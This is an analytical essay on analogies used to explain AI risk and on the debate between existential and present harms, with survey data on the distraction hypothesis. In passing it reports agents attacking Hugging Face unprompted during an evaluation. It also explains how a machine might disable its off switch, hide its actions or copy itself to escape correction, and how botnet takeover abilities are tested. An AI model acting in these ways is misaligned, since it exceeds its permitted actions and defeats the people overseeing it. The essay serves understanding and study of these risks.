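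Finally, a bomb does nothing by itself. American officials use the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, and Gibbons cites the Hugging Face attack to show that this is much harder with AI. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to leave their test environment. But a reader thinking of warheads would look for the person who gave the order, and might conclude that AI is dangerous only in the hands of bad people. A virus is a closer comparison because it spreads without orders, but it has the same limits as a computer worm.

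### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Some critics would keep the nuclear comparison but focus on a different effect of nuclear war. In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, February 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued that likening AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous dynamics of the arms race. They proposed comparing AI to nuclear winter instead, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and harvests would fail far from the fighting. They wrote that AI was already disrupting society through disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media.

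Nuclear winter is a good analogy for AI harms that spread from one system to another and are hard to predict. It fits less well with the sudden loss of control that many signers of the 2023 statement feared. It may also be a poor choice for the public, since people would first have to learn how soot affects harvests. The essay's emphasis on current disruption is close to the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from present harms.

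Gibbons objects to the comparison because governments use it to justify an AI race. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended racing for advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The following February, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons recalls that Albert Einstein regretted signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb. Germany never built one. Hendrycks used the comparison to ask for restraint, but it can also persuade people to hurry, because anyone who believes that AI is the next atomic bomb has a reason to want it before a rival does. Amodei's remark about North Korea could be used the same way, although he made it to argue for limits on chip sales.

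The *Foreign Affairs* article challenges Hendrycks's claim that the world has successfully managed nuclear risk. In 1963, President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine do today. Treaties and inspectors were only part of the reason. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and Sweden and Switzerland found the cost too high. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build the bomb and succeeded. Luck is also part of why there has been no nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships.

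This history weakens the argument that an IAEA for AI would work because the IAEA worked, but it does not make agreements useless. Klyman and Piliero recommend studying agreements that limit how states use a technology when they cannot stop it from spreading. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union notified each other of dangerous naval manoeuvres, and states could likewise notify each other of AI incidents or large training runs. The United States also shared a system of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, so there is some precedent for rivals exchanging safety technology. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

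### Scorpions, drivers and a room full of petrol

Most of these objections concern the technology, but the Cold War images that the columnist Kluth defends in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* are mainly about the rivals who hold it. In 1953, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth connects this image with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each does better by betraying the other. AI companies face a similar choice if they would all be safer going slowly but each expects the others to cheat.

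Kluth suspects that the scorpion image is too reassuring for AI. Players who meet repeatedly can settle into a stable arrangement, as the superpowers did through deterrence, but he sees nothing stable about AI. He prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, but either may start a fire by accident. Kluth links this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses, and if neither swerves, both crash.

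The two games imply opposite choices for a company whose rival is racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the company should race too, because slowing down alone is its worst outcome, while in Chicken it should swerve, because losing is better than crashing. Choosing between the games already requires a view on how likely a crash is and how bad it would be, which is what the public debate is about. Chicken is also a flawed model of AI, because a driver who swerves prevents the crash on his own, but a company that stops work can't prevent a disaster that its rival's system could cause alone. The analogy of the petrol-filled room doesn't have this flaw, since a single match is enough to burn everyone inside.

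Kluth accepts that the metaphors no longer fit once AI models become players themselves. The scorpions and drivers all represent people using a technology, and people generally want to avoid catastrophe, but AI may not.

### Whether extinction overwhelms the calculation

A different objection applies to any comparison that mentions extinction. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when weighed against extinction. It adds that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability, and that the argument should rest on probability.

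Even when extinction is at stake, its probability affects whether a precaution is worth taking, provided people do the calculation. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but would also delay new medicines, causing 100,000 deaths. If the chance of eight billion deaths is 1%, the expected toll is 80 million, so the law would prevent eight million expected deaths, far more than it would cause. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected toll is 80,000, so the law would prevent only 8,000 expected deaths and do more harm than good.

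Expected deaths can depend more on a catastrophe's probability than on whether it would cause extinction. Breakthrough Journal argues that the debate should be about catastrophes short of extinction, and discusses a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND. The study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. If such a war killed two billion people, a 1% chance of it would give 20 million expected deaths, a quarter of the figure for a 1% chance of extinction. Reducing the probability from 1% to 0.001% would lower expected deaths a thousandfold.

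The objection is much stronger against people who also count everyone who might live in the future. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, even a one-in-a-billion chance means an expected loss of 100,000 lives. Almost any extinction story would then justify great sacrifices, including one in which humanity dies out because it developed AI too slowly to prevent some other disaster. Campaigners can avoid this by counting only people alive today, but then they need the probability of extinction to be more than tiny.

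Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, which means more than 800 million expected deaths. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, responds that nobody can verify or falsify such claims and calls them unscientific, the World Journal reports. She has a point about the figure. If humanity is still here in ten years, that won't refute Hubinger's estimate, because a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival. But people can test some of the steps by which AI might cause a catastrophe, and they have done this with an extinction hypothesis before.

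### The check on whether the air would burn

In 1942, scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could get hot enough to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared the rate at which the reaction would release energy with the rate at which the atmosphere would dissipate it. If the energy always dissipated faster than it was released, the reaction would die out. They calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the first nuclear test went ahead in 1945.

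The Homeland Security News Wire article recommends the same discipline for AI and applies it to Amodei's warning of September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This claim is easier to test than a probability of extinction because it has a mechanism and a date. Researchers can measure whether agents can break into well-defended computers, keep control of them and spread to others. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model could take over only small, weakly defended systems by itself. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, said that people should heavily discount Amodei's fear but not ignore it.

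AI does not allow a test as conclusive as the one in 1942. The physicists had a single mechanism to rule out, whereas an AI that cannot build a botnet might still do serious damage in some other way. The air also stayed the same, while developers keep producing more capable models, so a result for Mythos may not hold for its successor. Testing AI can also be dangerous in itself, unlike the physicists' work on paper. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

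The 1942 case also raises the question of who has to provide the evidence. The article uses it to argue that people who warn of catastrophe should provide stronger evidence. But the physicists satisfied themselves that the air would not burn before the test went ahead. By that standard, a company would have to show, before releasing each more capable model, that its agents could not spread through well-defended networks.

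## The case for explaining AI as a new kind of agent

Some people think electricity and nuclear weapons are both misleading comparisons for AI because neither pursues a goal. An AI system that pursues a goal might look for a way around anything that blocks it, whereas a dynamo or a warhead won't, even though either can do great damage.

In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts. Stuart Russell (2022), a computer scientist at Berkeley, notes in *If We Succeed* that the word can apply to companies, nations and even thermostats. The warnings about AI concern agents that can pursue many kinds of goals and find their own means. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the best-known recent warning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Learning to Want*, part of the book's online supplement,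 says an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has feelings. Such an AI reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

### The argument in premises

The best-known comparisons between AI and other agents all serve the same argument:

1. AI systems may surpass people at reaching goals.
2. Their goals may differ from the ones people intended.
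3. People may be unable to correct or stop them.
4. People could then lose control.

Russell counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. He does not expect AI to overtake people at a single moment, because its abilities are so uneven. A search engine, for example, has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the opposite is true of a chess program. The argument therefore depends only on AI surpassing people at the abilities that decide who gets their way, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

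An AI system's goals can cause harm even if nobody intends it. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. If they leave out something they care about, the machine has no reason to protect it. Russell stresses that this can happen without the machine becoming conscious and inventing its own goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he complains that articles about autonomous weapons use images from the Terminator films, which suggest that the danger comes from humanoid, conscious and evil robots.

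His argument about correction starts with a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off first, so disabling the off switch helps it succeed. The same reasoning applies to a machine that cures cancer or calculates digits of pi. None of these machines needs a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because a machine can achieve almost any goal more easily if it is still running.

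As Russell recounts, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who can't effectively interfere with a machine had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The argument requires both a badly chosen goal and a machine that nobody can stop. If someone can stop the machine and try again, a bad goal is only a nuisance, and if the goal is right, being unable to stop the machine is much less worrying.

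The argument is also about what may happen, and its uncertainty grows with each premise. If someone gives each of the three premises a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is 12.5%. At 90% each, it is about 73%. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book expresses no such doubt. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a clear one, while more moderate campaigners think caution keeps academics, companies and governments willing to listen.

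### Chess players and gorillas

Yudkowsky has used chess to explain how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A spectator at a game between Garry Kasparov and a weaker player can't predict Kasparov's moves unless she plays as well as he does, but she can predict that he will win. The comparison is a reply to people who ask exactly how an AI would defeat humanity and reject the warning if they get no detailed answer.

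*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, by the blogger titotal, estimates how one-sided such a contest can be. A chess player rated d points below an opponent has a chance of winning of roughly 1 in 1 + 10^(d/400). By this formula, titotal would beat a master rated 2200 once in 500 games and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2853, once in 24,000. Even Carlsen would have about a 1 in 56 chance against the program Stockfish 14, which has an estimated rating of 3549. As titotal points out, the formula is crude for such large gaps.

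Chess, however, has fixed rules, one opponent and equal forces at the start. People facing a hostile AI could begin with far more resources, change the rules by shutting down data centres, and use other AI systems against it. Even in chess, extra resources can make up for less skill. One strong amateur beat Stockfish at the first attempt when the program started without a rook, but lost badly to a different program that started without its queen and was designed to exploit human mistakes. Defenders of the analogy can add that the real world offers a clever opponent many more options than a chessboard does, and they may be right. But chess can't show how large an advantage people would need, or whether they would have it.

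A thermostat, like a strong chess player, produces a predictable result by unpredictable steps. Its owner knows the room will be at 20°C tonight without knowing when the heating will come on. In chess, though, the stronger side is also trying to beat the weaker one. The chess example therefore illustrates what would happen if a more capable AI opposed people, though it is not evidence that one will.

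Russell uses gorillas to illustrate the loss of control. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. The stronger species can harm the weaker one without hating it, as when people clear a forest for farmland without thinking about the gorillas in it. Russell also said on a World Economic Forum podcast that systems more capable than humans in every relevant way would be, in a real sense, more powerful than humans.

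But gorillas did not design humans, whereas AI companies can choose their systems' goals, test early versions and decide whether to go ahead. Campanella (2024), retelling the gorilla problem for Project Syndicate, calls an intelligence that could marginalise humanity "as plausible as human evolution itself". Human evolution shows that one lineage can overtake another, but not how likely this is when the weaker side designs the stronger. Human power over gorillas also came from numbers, tools and shared knowledge, not just individual intelligence, since a lone person without tools could not overpower a gorilla.

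Russell treats the gorilla problem as something to solve because he accepts that people have some say over AI. He thinks a ban on general-purpose AI is unlikely and would be hard to enforce, so he wants researchers to understand why better AI might be bad for people. He argues that designers have an advantage over gorillas only if they can give a machine the right goals.

### King Midas and systems that understand requests

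King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food, drink and family turned to gold too, and he died in misery. Russell had used the story by 2014, in *Of myths and moonshine*, to illustrate a mathematical point. When a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalize this.

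Russell's *Human Compatible* gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. This objective leaves out safety and the law, so a car that took it literally would drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car may swerve through traffic to stay exactly at it. Each correction adds only one missing variable to the objective. Engineers can find most of the omissions by testing the car in a simulator or with a human driver ready to take over. Russell argues that nobody could run such tests on a superintelligent system that affects the whole world. An article on the King Midas problem by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, quotes him as saying that part of the risk is that the results may be irreversible.

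The Midas story is a poor description of how a chatbot handles an everyday request. Bau (2026) imagines asking for the cheapest way to get from Boston to Los Angeles by tomorrow, and adding that the seat need not be comfortable. The literal answer is to cut the traveller up and send the pieces by overnight post. A current chatbot would almost certainly suggest a cheap flight, because it has learned from human writing what people mean by such requests. Someone who hears only the Midas story may try a few requests, get sensible answers and conclude that the problem has gone away.

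Defenders reply that understanding a goal is different from having it. People know that evolution favours those who leave many descendants, yet they use contraception. An AI system might likewise know what its developers intended and still act on something else. This is a good reply to the claim that understanding guarantees obedience. However, the millions of sensible answers AI systems have given are evidence about their behaviour as well as their understanding, and make it less likely that today's systems have badly wrong goals in familiar situations. Those answers are weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it could resist its developers.

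Russell gives the algorithms that choose what people see on social media as a current example. Companies designed them to get more clicks. He argues that the algorithms did this partly by making users' preferences more extreme, because people with extreme views are more predictable. The companies stated their objective correctly but left out the effect on users' minds. Russell also blames the algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, a much larger claim that would need much more evidence than this mechanism provides.

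Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener also cited, better illustrates the problem of correction. The apprentice orders a broom to fetch water without saying how much, and then does not know how to make it stop.

### Tiger cubs and AI that developers "grow"

Geoffrey Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless she can be very sure that it won't want to kill her when it grows up. He told CBS in April 2025 that this was the best way to understand the risk "emotionally", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The image combines growing strength with an uncertain temperament. Unlike the chess and gorilla comparisons, it also conveys that there is still time to act while the animal is small. In the same interview, Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would take over, and called this a "wild guess".

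People know more about how a tiger will behave than the comparison assumes. Tigers evolved to hunt, and keepers know from long experience what the adults do. AI has no such evolutionary history, and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, argues that superintelligent machines would have no intrinsic desire to preserve themselves. Russell's coffee example is a reply to this, since a machine could resist being switched off without any such desire. But people would still only be obstacles to that machine, whereas a tiger may see its owner as food. The comparison therefore suggests the wrong motive, even if Hinton is right about the danger.

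A cub also grows whether or not its owner wants it to, while companies choose to train stronger AI systems and try to shape how they behave. Hinton himself later proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Fortune, August 2025), an option no tiger owner has. The proposal may not work, but it assumes that people have some influence over AI's temperament.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software. To make a language model, engineers choose a design and a vast amount of text, then run a procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to make the model's predictions slightly better. Nobody chooses the individual numbers, and no line of code specifies the model's goals. In *Grown, Not Crafted*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI systems violate many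 assumptions people usually make about human inventions. Their description helps explain how a system could end up with goals that no engineer intended. It also suggests why those goals might be hard to correct, since engineers can't simply find a faulty line of code and rewrite it.

"Grown" describes training more accurately than the other images do, though it may suggest that engineers merely wait to see what comes up, when in fact they reward some answers, penalise others and test the results. Farmers also grow wheat without understanding most of its genes, and people eat it safely. Dog breeders produced gentle animals long before anyone knew about DNA. Defenders can fairly reply that breeders had many generations to correct their mistakes, and that the dogs never became more capable than the breeders, but this reply depends on AI surpassing people and escaping correction. The word "grown"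 alone gives people a reason to test AI carefully, but it isn't evidence that AI's goals will be bad.

### What analogies cannot prove

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with long parables and analogies, instead of the evidence readers would expect. The founders have a commercial interest in rejecting a case for stopping AI development, but their objection is fair wherever an analogy replaces evidence. None of the three premises can rest on an analogy alone, because each is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, what training will produce or what people will be able to prevent.

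Judging whether AI surpasses people requires tests and evidence about its work outside them. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) observes that systems that had struggled with basic reasoning two years earlier were drafting legal briefs and solving advanced mathematical problems. These abilities are much better evidence than skill at chess because they are broader, but they still don't show that AI could overpower people.

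Evidence about an AI system's goals has to come from its behavior, especially when it has a chance to do something its developers would forbid. The unprompted attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can do serious things their developers did not intend, but it would take more evidence to support the stronger claim that agents have lasting goals that conflict with human interests.

The third premise depends partly on how people design AI, and Russell offers a mathematical argument that they could design it to accept correction. Suppose a robot could carry out a plan that has an 80% chance of giving its owner a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of doing harm of 20. If the robot goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it leaves the off switch working and the owner stops every harmful plan, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A robot that is uncertain about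 what its owner wants therefore has a reason to let her switch it off. For a robot that is certain the plan is good, going ahead and deferring are both worth 10. But if the owner would press the switch by mistake 5% of the time, deferring is worth only 9.5, so this robot has a reason to disable the switch.

This calculation shows that an intelligent machine need not resist correction. But it assumes that the owner knows what she wants and acts accordingly, and Russell acknowledges that people often do not. A machine that watched someone make a losing move at chess might conclude that she wanted to lose. Russell also worries that someone could deploy an unsafe design. The proof concerns an idealised robot, so we still need experiments to learn how a language model behaves when people try to correct it.

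A review of the book in Lawfare, a legal site, calls the thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question is easy to overlook in the chess and gorilla comparisons because one side is already much stronger. People may get years of experience with weaker systems first, or very little.

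### Whether calling AI an agent assumes the conclusion

The main objection to explaining AI this way is that it assumes what is in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species. A separate species has interests of its own and competes with others for space and food, so anyone who accepts this picture has already accepted, before hearing any evidence, that AI will have goals that conflict with ours. The gorilla and tiger comparisons are especially open to this objection because both use animals.

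Defenders reply that calling AI a tool also makes an assumption. A hammer works only while someone is using it, so the comparison suggests that people will always direct AI and can always stop it, which is also disputed. Samuel Butler included the same argument in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, whose characters have fought a civil war over machinery. One side says that people are creating their own successors, and the other replies that machines are only extra limbs of the human body.

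Each side is right that the other's picture assumes something, but how well each picture fits depends on the system. "Tool" is accurate for a calculator, and for a chatbot that corrects spelling when asked. It is less accurate for the agents that attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. But those agents were bad at hiding what they had done, so "superior species" would also have been misleading. A speaker can avoid both assumptions by describing how long a system works without approval, how it responds to obstacles and whether people can reliably stop it. Russell's broad definition of an agent also helps, because it includes thermostats, so calling a system an agent does not imply that it is a rival species.

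### Loss of control in plain words

The following explanation is about 150 words long and uses no animals, games or legends. Each sentence appears beside the premise it conveys, so a listener who disagrees can see which step she rejects.

| Explanation | Premise |
|---|---|
| AI companies are building systems that work towards a goal on their own and try another way when the first one fails. | AI may surpass people at reaching goals |
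| These systems may one day do this better than people can, even when the task is to persuade someone or break into a computer. | AI may surpass people at reaching goals |
| Engineers do not write a system's goals line by line, but train it until it behaves well in tests. | Its goals may differ from those intended |
| It may therefore have learned to aim at something slightly different from what they wanted, without anyone noticing. | Its goals may differ from those intended |
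| It need not be angry or even conscious. | Its goals may differ from those intended |
| If people then tried to stop it, they would be in the way of its goal, so it might hide what it was doing or copy itself to other computers. | People may be unable to correct it |
| If such systems were running businesses, power grids or armies by then, people might never get back the power to decide how things are run. | People could lose control |
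| Nobody knows how likely this is, because each step could fail to happen. | All of them are uncertain |

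## The case for starting from present harms

The Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of an algorithm that flagged claims as suspicious. This is an example of a present harm, meaning one that AI already causes or that people widely expect it to cause soon. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, cite the scandal as one that investigative journalists helped to expose. There is no doubt that it happened, whereas nobody knows how likely people are to lose control of AI.

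People who explain AI risk to the public may start with present harms for either of two reasons. Some think these harms deserve priority because they are real and fall on identifiable people. Others worry mainly about catastrophe, and think that familiar harms will win support for rules that also reduce the larger risk. Both groups might use the example of the Dutch parents. But if governments stopped using biased algorithms, the first group would have much of what it wanted, while the second would still have most of its work to do.

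### Priority for people already harmed

Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is the best-known statement of the first reason. It appeared in June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Its examples included biased systems that could deny people welfare, medical care or asylum, and facial recognition that autocratic states already use to track people. The editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race for AI, which brings tech companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also thought doomsday talk let executives and technologists dominate the discussion, at the expense of people who study or suffer the existing harms.

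Another reply to the statement, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. COVID-19 was still spreading, and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. It also argued that the industry leaders who signed should have shut down their data centres if they believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. This is a fair challenge to an executive who warns of imminent extinction and keeps building AI. But urgency also depends on how long it takes to prepare, so a threat that isn't imminent can still require work now.

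Another complaint, made in BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), is that the prospect of extinction makes misinformation, privacy hazards and the loss of creative work seem trivial. Some prominent people have made this comparison. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes Max Tegmark as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter", and Geoffrey Hinton as calling the prospect of AI replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Tegmark is right that these issues would not matter after extinction, but that does not tell a government how to divide its efforts now.

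*Nature and the machines*, which defends the warnings, argues that the journal Nature ignored the consequences of being wrong, and that an influential journal should consider them before it tells people to stop discussing a danger. If the journal dismissed a real risk of extinction, the mistake could be irreversible. This is a good reason to keep investigating the risk, but it doesn't show that public explanations of AI should start with extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them.

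More recent critics have examined who decides what counts as a safety problem. Silva reviews the frameworks in which leading AI companies state what would make them hold back a model. Most set thresholds for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control. Few, NVIDIA's and Cohere's among them, set any threshold for discrimination, so under most frameworks a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for housing or jobs would not trigger the same safeguards. Silva concludes that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

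The missing thresholds are a real gap in the frameworks, but the reason for their absence is harder to establish. Silva attributes it to a Western idea of the human that excludes Black people, and to the movement's intellectual roots in eugenics. A company might also leave out discrimination because existing laws prohibit it, or because its framework covers only new and dangerous abilities.

Other critics question whether the argument for existential risk is strong enough. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes recent versions of the argument that AI agents would seek power, and says that such unprecedented political concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. This criticism would apply even if warnings of extinction took no attention or resources away from other problems.

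Starting from present harms can also leave people out, because campaigners still have to choose which victims to begin with. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the usual focus on immediate harms does not adequately describe what AI may do in the global South, and gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of damage that began before language models.

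### What the distraction hypothesis predicts

Many of these critics rely on the distraction hypothesis, which is that hearing about existential risk makes people less concerned about present harms. Its truth doesn't depend on whether present harms deserve priority or whether the danger of extinction is real.

The main test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 from the United States. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

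Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

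The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
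| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
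| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm. Six of the seven figures for immediate harm are also positive, though only one of those is significant; if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the figures should be negative. The seventh, from the second experiment, is a fall of 0.42 points that just missed significance. The third experiment repeated the question and found a small rise. Judging from its unadjusted P value (0.45), the true effect is probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a slight distraction is still possible.

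In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but about equal in impact. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. Gilardi added, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the public debate should not be "either-or".

These ratings have a weakness as a test of distraction, because a person with limited attention can still rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten. The first two experiments also asked participants to rank the harms, but the published test of the hypothesis uses the ratings.

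### Newsrooms, legislatures and research

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, so the experiments could not show the effects of reading such headlines for years. They also could not test the decisions of institutions. Editors have limited space, parliamentary committees have limited time and foundations have limited money, so present harms could get less of each even if no citizen became less concerned about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

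*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this institutional version as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies turn the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects would distract from the harms AI causes today.

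Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise in investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of extinction. They add that more investment could also pay for work on current problems. One of the colleagues, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so critics may want an independent assessment. Still, anyone who claims that one topic displaced another needs evidence of what would have happened without the first.

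News coverage mentions the social and legal risks of AI far more often than existential ones, which gives little support to the idea that talk of extinction displaces other concerns. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that described negative effects of AI. Of these, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9% mentioned legal risks and violations of rights, and 7.24% mentioned existential risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

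However, a count of articles does not show which stories led the front page. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls. The language model they used to sort the harms into categories also made many errors, although they kept only the six categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference between societal and existential risks.

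*Nature*'s complaint that executives dominate the discussion may also be less true in some countries. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, found that academics, not politicians, led it. Academics are still an elite, so this only partly answers the complaint that other people are left out.

The strongest evidence that governments are being distracted from present harms comes from international meetings. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) describes a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said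 that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with problems such as bias, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies do deal with them.

National and state policymakers have continued to deal with present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. The 2025 state bills that Curl and Rozenshtein counted also dealt with present harms such as deepfakes and biased decisions. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was aimed largely at catastrophic risks, but the governor vetoed it. In Britain, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers.

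Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the feared distraction had affected neither individual opinions nor the groups that lobby governments. In his view, people concerned with safety and people concerned with ethics had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

The most detailed figures on research come from Silva, who used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, though their number rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences grew. At the conferences on machine learning and language, where nearly all the safety papers appeared, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2% in 2025.

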